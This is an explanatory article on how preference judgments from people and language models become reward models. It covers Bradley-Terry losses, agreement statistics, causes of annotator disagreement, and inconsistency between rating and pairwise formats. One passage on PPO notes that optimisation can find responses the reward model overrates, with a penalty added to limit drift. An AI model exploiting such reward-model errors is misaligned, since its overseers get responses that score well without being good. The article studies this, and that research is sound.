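# Disagreement and technical difficulties in collecting preference feedback from humans and language models

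## How does preference feedback become a reward model?

Preference feedback is training data in which each item records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers of language models collect it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a condolence letter strikes the right tone. They use the judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a language model.

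Annotators, the people who supply the preference judgments, often disagree with one another, sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, and may answer differently when the form of the question changes. How much this harms the trained model depends on how the process uses each judgment and combines them.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then used the comparisons to train agents without access to the tasks' own reward functions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Language models now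 supply much of the data. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF that AI feedback "became the default", at an estimated cost of under one cent per label, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human label.

### Collecting the judgment

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert gave two chatbots the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One wrote tidy rhyming couplets. The other wrote a looser poem about how the goldfish's supposed three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. An annotator who picks the second completes a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which one the annotator preferred.

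Lambert's two poems came from rival products. A training team more often samples both responses from the model it is training or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels are most useful on the kind of text the model produces. Teams also save reading time by collecting rankings of several responses. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

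The two basic forms of feedback are ratings, in which the annotator scores one response on its own, for example from 1 to 7, and pairwise choices, in which the annotator picks the better of two responses, sometimes with a tie allowed. Many pairwise interfaces also record the strength of the preference. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one response. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual practice is to reduce these graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and a strong one get the same label. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference in Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped this requirement in Llama 3 because the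 benefit shrank with scale.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Call the numbers for the two poems $r_A$ and $r_B$. To connect them to a human choice, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

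$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score difference of 0 means even odds. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in points between two players giving a probability of winning.

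Training then adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model currently scores the looser poem 1 point above the tidy one. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the looser poem and 1.31 if they chose the tidy one. The steepness of the loss determines how strongly one example affects the score gap, and it equals one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. It is 0.27 if the annotator chose the looser poem and 0.73 if they chose the tidy one. Here, a label that contradicts the current scores has almost three times the effect of one that confirms them, whether it reflects a real insight or a misclick.

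To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Without the cap, a single wrong label on an obvious comparison can produce a very large loss.

Ties need separate treatment because the formula has no outcome for "equally good". Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded only the pairs that the contractor could not compare. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which compared ratings with pairwise choices, discarded all ties. Its LLM annotator (a language model prompted to judge in place of a person) was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model judged each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and the study counted a reversed preference as a tie.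 Ties made up 47.1% of the model's comparisons, so almost half of its pairwise labels were not used to train the reward model.

Ratings call for a different loss, because each one concerns a single response. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the ratings from the 1–7 range to a target $a'$ between 0 and 1 and trained a scoring function $f_\theta$ to match it by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \big(\sigma(f_\theta(x,y)) - a'(x,y)\big)^2.$$

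If a rating of 1 maps to 0 and a rating of 7 maps to 1, a poem rated 5 has a target of 0.67, and the loss is zero when $f_\theta$ is about 0.69. This version uses every label, including equal ratings for the two poems, and it determines the absolute level of the rewards as well as the gap between them. However, it relies on annotators using the scale in the same way. If one person gives a 5 to poems that another person would give a 6, the regression fits that difference as if it reflected the poems' quality, while each person's pairwise choices are unaffected.

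### Using the scores

With the reward model in hand, the developers can stop asking annotators. In Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage the language model answered some 31,000 prompts for which no person had labelled anything. For each answer the reward model returned a score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. Apart from an optional term that preserves general language skills, the quantity it maximised was

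$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, on responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Optimisation finds the responses that people would like and also the ones that the reward model overrates, and the further the language model drifts from the text on which annotators gave their opinions, the less anyone knows about which is which.

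Best-of-n selection is simpler than reinforcement learning. The developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues used $n = 64$ with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The language model does not change, and only the order of the scores matters, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. This makes best-of-n convenient for comparing two sets of labels, because any difference in the selected responses comes from the reward models and not from a training algorithm. Overrated responses remain a problem, though, because the highest of 64 scores is more likely than a typical score to be an overestimate.

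### Three assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in this process: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining judgments from annotators who disagree recovers the true signal.

Each of these assumptions can fail when annotators compare two goldfish poems. Someone with no preference still has to pick one if the form offers no tie, and that choice counts as much in the loss as one made with conviction. Someone who likes the looser poem may take "better" to mean "better rhymed" and choose the other. The third assumption is built into the formula, where the score depends on the prompt and the response but not on who is judging. If 73% of annotators always prefer the looser poem and the rest always prefer the tidy one, the score gap is 1. Across many annotators, the gap would be the same if every annotator wavered and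 picked the looser poem 73% of the time. Yet in the first case, more than a quarter of annotators get a result they reliably dislike.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the assumptions as matters of degree. They think the process works reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They expect many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response to meet these conditions, but they are less sure about judgments that depend on values.

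Ouyang and colleagues found some direct evidence for a common signal, at least within one workforce. They split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The drop of less than three points means that most of what the models learned carried over to the held-out group. But the team had selected these contractors with a screening test, and people recruited to a common standard are an easy case for the third assumption.

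### Measures of agreement

Since nobody can observe a preference directly, researchers give the same item to several annotators and compare the labels. The agreement rate is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to read too much into this rate, because two people who label at random will still agree on some items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the definition

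$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's version is for two annotators; a relative, Fleiss's kappa, handles more. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators made the same pick in 72.1% of cases, which sounds comfortable. But two people guessing would match in half of all cases, and Fleiss's kappa was only 0.421.

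Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Its advantage for ratings is that the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. With squared differences, a 5 against a 6 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36, whereas plain kappa treats both as simple misses. Alpha also copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, which suits projects where nobody labels everything. For single grades on a scale from 0 to 4, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571. The average grade of a panel was steadier, at 0.802 on a related measure of reliability. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, though it does nothing about errors that everyone on the panel shares.

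Ties complicate all of this, and their effect depends on an easily missed scoring rule. Exact matching counts "tie" against "A" as a disagreement, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave half a point when only one of the two labels was a tie. The table shows what a reported agreement of 60% means under each rule, assuming that both annotators choose "tie" equally often and divide their other answers evenly between the two responses. The 30.9% and 47.1% rows use the tie shares that Bansal and colleagues found in pairwise choices by people and GPT-3.5-Turbo, respectively; the 70% row is hypothetical.

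| Share of ties | Chance agreement, exact match | Kappa at 60% | Chance agreement, half credit | Weighted kappa at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.20 | 50.0% | 0.20 |
| 30.9% | 33.4% | 0.40 | 54.8% | 0.12 |
| 47.1% | 36.2% | 0.37 | 61.1% | −0.03 |
| 70% | 53.5% | 0.14 | 74.5% | −0.57 |

Under exact matching, 60% agreement is more impressive with a moderate number of ties, because a third option makes two guessers less likely to match. Chance agreement rises above the 50% of a two-way choice only when ties exceed two thirds of all answers. With half credit, every increase in ties makes 60% less impressive, because answering "tie" never scores below half a point. At GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of ties, two random labellers would reach 61%. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement under the half-credit rule between one person and the majority of three others. If both sides chose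 "tie" 30.9% of the time, the weighted kappa would be only about 0.18.

Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one label dominates. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* also answered a yes-or-no question about completeness and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa on those answers was 0.411, although the reported figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.846 on the same data. Neither value is the true one because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, chance agreement is not observed. It is calculated from a model of how annotators would have answered without the agreement of interest, and kappa and AC1 use different models.

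## How often do human annotators disagree, and why?

Researchers often quote two agreement rates from 2022 together. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled OpenAI's InstructGPT data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Both figures are dated, because the annotators were judging models far weaker than today's. The two teams also measured different things, so the gap of almost ten points is poor evidence that OpenAI had better annotators.

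### Published agreement rates

Anthropic's figure comes from comparing researchers with crowd workers on about 320 examples. The company had picked its workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

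OpenAI's figure measures agreement among contractors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the screening test favoured people who agreed with the researchers' own labels. Screening does not seem to explain the higher rate, however, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors, and this group agreed 77.3% of the time.

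Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers did some of the labelling themselves. They agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when they compared a model's summary with one written by a person. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. An agreement rate in the low seventies does not necessarily mean that annotators were careless. On one set of comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

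Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts and agreed only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on a summarisation task. If they chose each option equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, which gives kappas of about 0.17 and 0.28. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Their kappa of about 0.47 is almost equal to the 0.45 for Ouyang and colleagues, whose raw agreement was higher, at 72.6%.

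Ties can change an agreement rate more than any of these factors. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues and could answer "About the same". Excluding ties raised agreement from 47.4% to 65.1% and kappa from 0.189 to 0.304. Anthropic left ties and the weakest preferences out of its data, and the summarisation project excluded every comparison on which either judge was indifferent. Their agreement rates therefore cover only cases in which people had a preference.

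Annotators also agree less when one question covers several qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A refusal, for example, can be safer but less helpful, and annotators probably weigh the two qualities differently when a single question covers both. Some questions produce hardly any agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. These 2026 rates are no higher than those from 2022, but the tasks differ too much to establish a trend.

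The highest figures come from teams that filter their labels before they measure agreement. For *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Agreement, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest annotations for each response. It rose to 0.791 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining annotators still differed by more than two points. By the end, the team and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

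Filtering also raised measured agreement on pairwise choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) started with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping samples with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for a larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

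The filter produces some of that rise automatically. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them will always match, so keeping the three closest labels always gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer's six-level preference scale, and weaker still where only three people labelled a sample. Still, the kappa of 0.89 describes only the labels the filter kept, and measuring how often people disagree requires the unfiltered labels.

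### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied those unfiltered labels in two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs and either called a tie or marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response. Zhang and colleagues worked out each annotator's preference from the difference between their ratings of the two responses, counting one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs because its makers dropped those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the dataset, restored them, bringing the total to 12,000.

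In one analysis, a pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the figures for the filtered HelpSteer data.

The two percentages depend partly on how many people labelled each pair. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response, but each mistakenly picks the other one 10% of the time. Two annotators will then split on 18% of pairs and four annotators on 34%. So MultiPref would show more divergence than a dataset with fewer annotators per pair, even if its annotators were no more divided. A modest error rate could produce a share close to the 39%. A stricter and more informative count includes only pairs where each response had at least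 one annotator who significantly preferred it. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. This count reverses the order of the two datasets and suggests that much of the divergence in MultiPref involves a slight preference on at least one side.

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning one or more causes to each pair. Their kappa, which required an exact match on the whole set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, so the percentages below are approximate.

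| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
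| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. A prompt is underspecified when the two responses interpret it in different but reasonable ways. For example, a HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a server and listed its strengths, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. In one of the refusal cases, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there are none, and the other began to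 list some.

The causes of disagreement depend heavily on the prompts, as the zeros in the HelpSteer2 column show. MultiPref includes prompts from a set that Anthropic collected to draw out harmful answers, while almost all of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. A team collecting labels can expect its annotators to disagree about refusals when the requests are risky, and mostly about length and layout when they are everyday ones.

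Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, with over 75% influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their taxonomy makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, including pairs on which all annotators agree. To show that length causes disagreement, the coders would have to check how often it differs as much in uncontested pairs, but they looked only at contested ones. Some disagreements in the "errors" row may also come from annotators' mistakes, because some annotators may miss a false statement that others notice. This was a possible cause in almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases.

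### Who the annotators are

Disagreement seems to depend partly on who is labelling, not only on careless mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and note that annotators for DICES, a dataset of safety annotations, disagreed substantially, and that demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement. A developer who recruits from a different population may therefore get different labels for the same responses, however careful each annotator is.

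PRISM is a dataset of individual preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that preferences about model responses are subjective and depend on context. PRISM focused on topics where values vary widely, and its participants wrote their own prompts. That makes it a good record of what people from many places want from a chatbot, but it complicates comparisons between groups. Two people may give different feedback because they hold different values or because they asked about different things.

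Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), reduces this problem by including 2,582 prompts, each annotated by at least ten people. The paper also found that language models tend to answer alike. Even responses sampled from several models varied too little to show how preferences differ along two of the main dimensions on which values vary around the world. If no response expresses what a group wants, its members may agree with everyone else or pick more or less at random, and in either case their choices will not reveal the difference in values.

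Annotators with professional training can also disagree widely. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from language models to invented messages about mental health. After a joint 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists used a detailed rubric to score each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, an estimate of how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. By convention, anything below 0.40 counts as poor reliability. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over those that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder).

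In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. The first asked before anything else whether a response could hurt someone, the second cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. They disagreed most sharply about the factor "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 responses got a 2. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first had given a 4.

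Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical frameworks and argue that neither a better rubric nor more raters would remove it. The interviews and the regularity of the scores make carelessness an unlikely cause, but a better rubric might still reduce the disagreement. It could state whether a response must include the reminder, which would bring the scores together without settling whether that rule is right. Part of the low reliability comes from the rating format, because a consistently stricter rater lowers these statistics even when they prefer the same responses as the other raters. With only three psychiatrists, it is hard to separate a school of thought from one person's habits.

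### Noise or information?

An annotator who disagrees with the others may have made a mistake or may have a different opinion. Developers who think most disagreements are mistakes can collect more labels and average them, or drop the contested pairs. But if most are differences of opinion, both methods remove information about how preferences differ, which the reward model should have learned.

The argument that disagreement is noise starts from labels that are hard to defend. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data. On about a quarter of the pairs, the models gave a higher average score to the response that the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over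 a paragraph of sensible advice. The team also had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly contradicted the annotator, and on 95.6% of the 500 where they most strongly supported the annotator.

Combining labels improved agreement in the OpenAI summarisation project, where a single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three contractors agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one person missed something another had seen, though the figure may also reflect some pressure to agree. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who repeated a comparison after three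 days preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time, so at least some of the disagreement between people must come from this inconsistency.

Developers also have a practical reason to filter, because a reward model needs a target. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded contested pairs because they could not confidently estimate the right answer from the labels. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's filtered data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's data scored 73.9%. The prompts, responses and training methods also differed, so filtering may explain only part of the gap. In the summarisation project, neither excluding low-confidence labels nor excluding workers with poor agreement improved the reward model.

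Researchers usually flag a label as an error when a model trained on many people's labels disagrees with it, but such a model would also disagree with a sincere minority view. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of the noise in public preference datasets that range from very little to almost 50%. If half the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, they would be no more informative than coin flips, so an estimate near 50% means either that the dataset is nearly worthless or that the method counts some genuine preferences as errors.

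The best evidence that disagreement is more than random error is that it has a pattern. Safety judgments in DICES varied with raters' demographic groups, and one psychiatrist gave the same low score to 92% of responses for a reason that he or she could explain. Random mistakes would not produce either result. When people differ systematically, an average may represent nobody's view. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 and another gives it 2, the mean of 3 matches neither one's standard for what a safe response should include.

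Pursuing agreement for its own sake can also make the labels worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a research team that classified television programmes by their violence and wrote its coding rules to maximise agreement. The coders agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The rules defined violence in a way that was easier to apply consistently but no longer matched the viewers' idea of it.

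Chua and colleagues argue that the usual process discards good answers as well as dissenting opinions. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed, but a pairwise choice allows only one winner. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each judged acceptable by a majority.

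The share of prompts with two or more majority winners is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. The participants' written explanations are stronger evidence. Some participants gave coherent local or cultural reasons for accepting a response that a single-winner rule would discard.

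Kraus and Kroll think the two sides are often talking about different tasks. At one end of their scale are tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where a dissenting label is wrong. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave some ambiguous cases, such as saying what a blurry image shows. At the other end are judgments that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist, and they would keep the disagreement in these. They add that even these tasks produce some mistakes, so researchers should first clarify the instructions and run small pilots to see which disagreements remain.

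This rule is sensible, but preference data rarely sit at one point on the scale. A single comparison of two chatbot answers can involve a factual error, an ambiguous request and a taste for short paragraphs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate valid disagreements from invalid ones within a dataset. Its method filters out logically inconsistent labels and keeps differences of degree, as when two annotators both call the first response good but one calls the second normal and the other calls it bad. This preserves much less disagreement than Zhang and colleagues would want, because in the disagreements the paper describes as valid, both annotators still prefer the same response.

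Preference labels alone may not show why annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish lasting differences between people from ties hidden by a forced choice. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some annotators may have had no preference at all. When collecting pairwise choices for HelpSteer2, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a decision. They then found that 22% of samples averaged out to zero, for instance because two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Those three people might have had different tastes, or they might all have chosen a tie if the form had allowed it.

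## Does the preferred response depend on how the question is put?

Researchers can ask annotators to rate individual responses or to choose between two. If annotators had stable preferences and both formats captured them, the response with the higher rating would also win the direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses and got different results for nearly 60% of pairs. That figure overstates the effect of the format, because most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format and different people answered in each. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs, and in 12% in a later study that gave both formats to the same people.

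### One set of responses, two formats

The experiment used about 5,200 instructions, most of them from Dolly, a public set of prompts written by people. Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B write five responses to each, which makes ten possible pairs per instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and made 46,500 pairwise choices, for a total of about 71,000 labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied another 6,000 labels on a random sample of 500 pairs. Four workers rated each of the 1,000 responses in the sample, and four compared each pair. Bansal and colleagues asked both the workers and the model to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgement.

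To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into preferences. For example, one instruction asked for three beach activities. If "surf, swim, build castles" gets a 5 and "hike, climb, birding" gets a 2, the ratings imply a preference for the first list. Equal ratings imply a tie. Feedback inconsistency occurs when the implied preference differs from the answer in the direct comparison, including when only one of the two is a tie.

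By this definition, feedback was inconsistent on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, but its tables support this order. The table below regroups the published percentages. Bansal and colleagues do not report the groupings, the kappas or the last row, which are calculated here from their published tables.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
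|---|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the pairwise choice only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Cohen's kappa between formats | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Agreement where neither format gave a tie | 66% | 62% |

Ties account for about three quarters of the mismatches between the two formats in the human feedback. One format gave a tie and the other a preference in 45.0% of all pairs, while the two formats favoured opposite responses in 14.2%. When both gave a preference, they favoured the same response about two times in three, which is better than chance but well short of what a developer would expect from two measurements of the same thing.

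The kappas are very low. The two formats matched on 40.6% of the human comparisons. Chance alone would produce 33%, given each format's shares of ties and wins. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they matched on 42.0%, compared with 38% expected by chance. By this measure, the response favoured by the ratings is a poor predictor of the answer to the direct question.

Ties were common partly because raters mostly used the upper part of the scale. About 80% of responses scored above 4. People often gave a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly gave 5 or 6 and gave a 7 less than 5% of the time. When most responses get one of two or three scores, responses of different quality will often tie.

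Rounding may also have moved some pairs into or out of the tie category. In the paper's worked examples, three workers' ratings are averaged and rounded to a whole number. Averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both round to 6, a tie, while 6.33 and 6.67 round to 6 and 7, a preference. One example of inconsistent feedback depends on a similarly small gap. Raters gave both responses fairly high ratings, 6, 7 and 5 for one and 7, 6 and 7 for the other, which became scores of 6 and 7. Two of the three people who compared the responses directly picked the one that scored 6.

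Most mismatches between people's ratings and their choices involved two responses with similar ratings. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.28 points when the ratings and choices favored opposite responses, compared with 1.58 when they favored the same one. Since the smallest possible gap is one point, at least 72% of the reversals had a gap of exactly one. The four workers who compared a pair also disagreed with each other more when the ratings and choices did not match.

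### Who answered, and what they saw

Thirteen workers supplied all the human ratings and thirteen others supplied all the pairwise choices, so the human results mix the effect of the format with differences between people. Raters also scored the two responses in a pair separately, so a strict rater may have scored one and a generous rater the other. The inconsistency rate varied little when the analysis was repeated with different sets of three workers (a standard deviation of 1.6 points), but in every set the ratings and the choices still came from different people.

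A fair test would compare the mismatch between formats with the mismatch between two groups of people using the same format. The closest available figure for the second is the 62.7% agreement between one person and the majority of three others on pairwise choices. That figure gives half credit for ties. Agreement between formats is 63.1% under the same rule and 40.6% without it. Agreement was therefore about the same whether both the people and the format changed or only the people did. Format could still have some effect that this comparison hides, because the comparison between formats pooled three workers on each side, which should have made those labels steadier.

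GPT-3.5-Turbo avoids this problem because the same model answered in both formats. It agreed with the human majority on 60.5% of pairwise choices, only slightly less often than a person did. But when corrected for chance using the tie rates above, agreement is only about 0.08 for the model, compared with 0.18 for the person. The model's ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.9 points, compared with 1.08 for another person's. Its tendency to give 5s and 6s probably kept its difference small, since scores near the usual one are rarely far from anyone else's.

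The model's two prompts differed in whether they asked for reasoning, as well as in format. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to think step by step before giving a score, but when choosing between responses it had to print only the name of the better one. Some of the 58.0% inconsistency may come from this difference. The experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the format, because it included no ratings without reasoning and no choices with it.

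The definition of a tie also varied. Humans choosing between responses could select "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", wording that discourages ties. The model's prompt offered no tie option, and its answer counted as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses, which does not necessarily indicate equal preference. In ratings, a tie was two equal scores. Because of these differences, even an annotator with stable opinions could look inconsistent.

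Newer models were somewhat more consistent in a small follow-up. Inconsistency was 54% for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of about four points. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the LLM annotators that developers use today.

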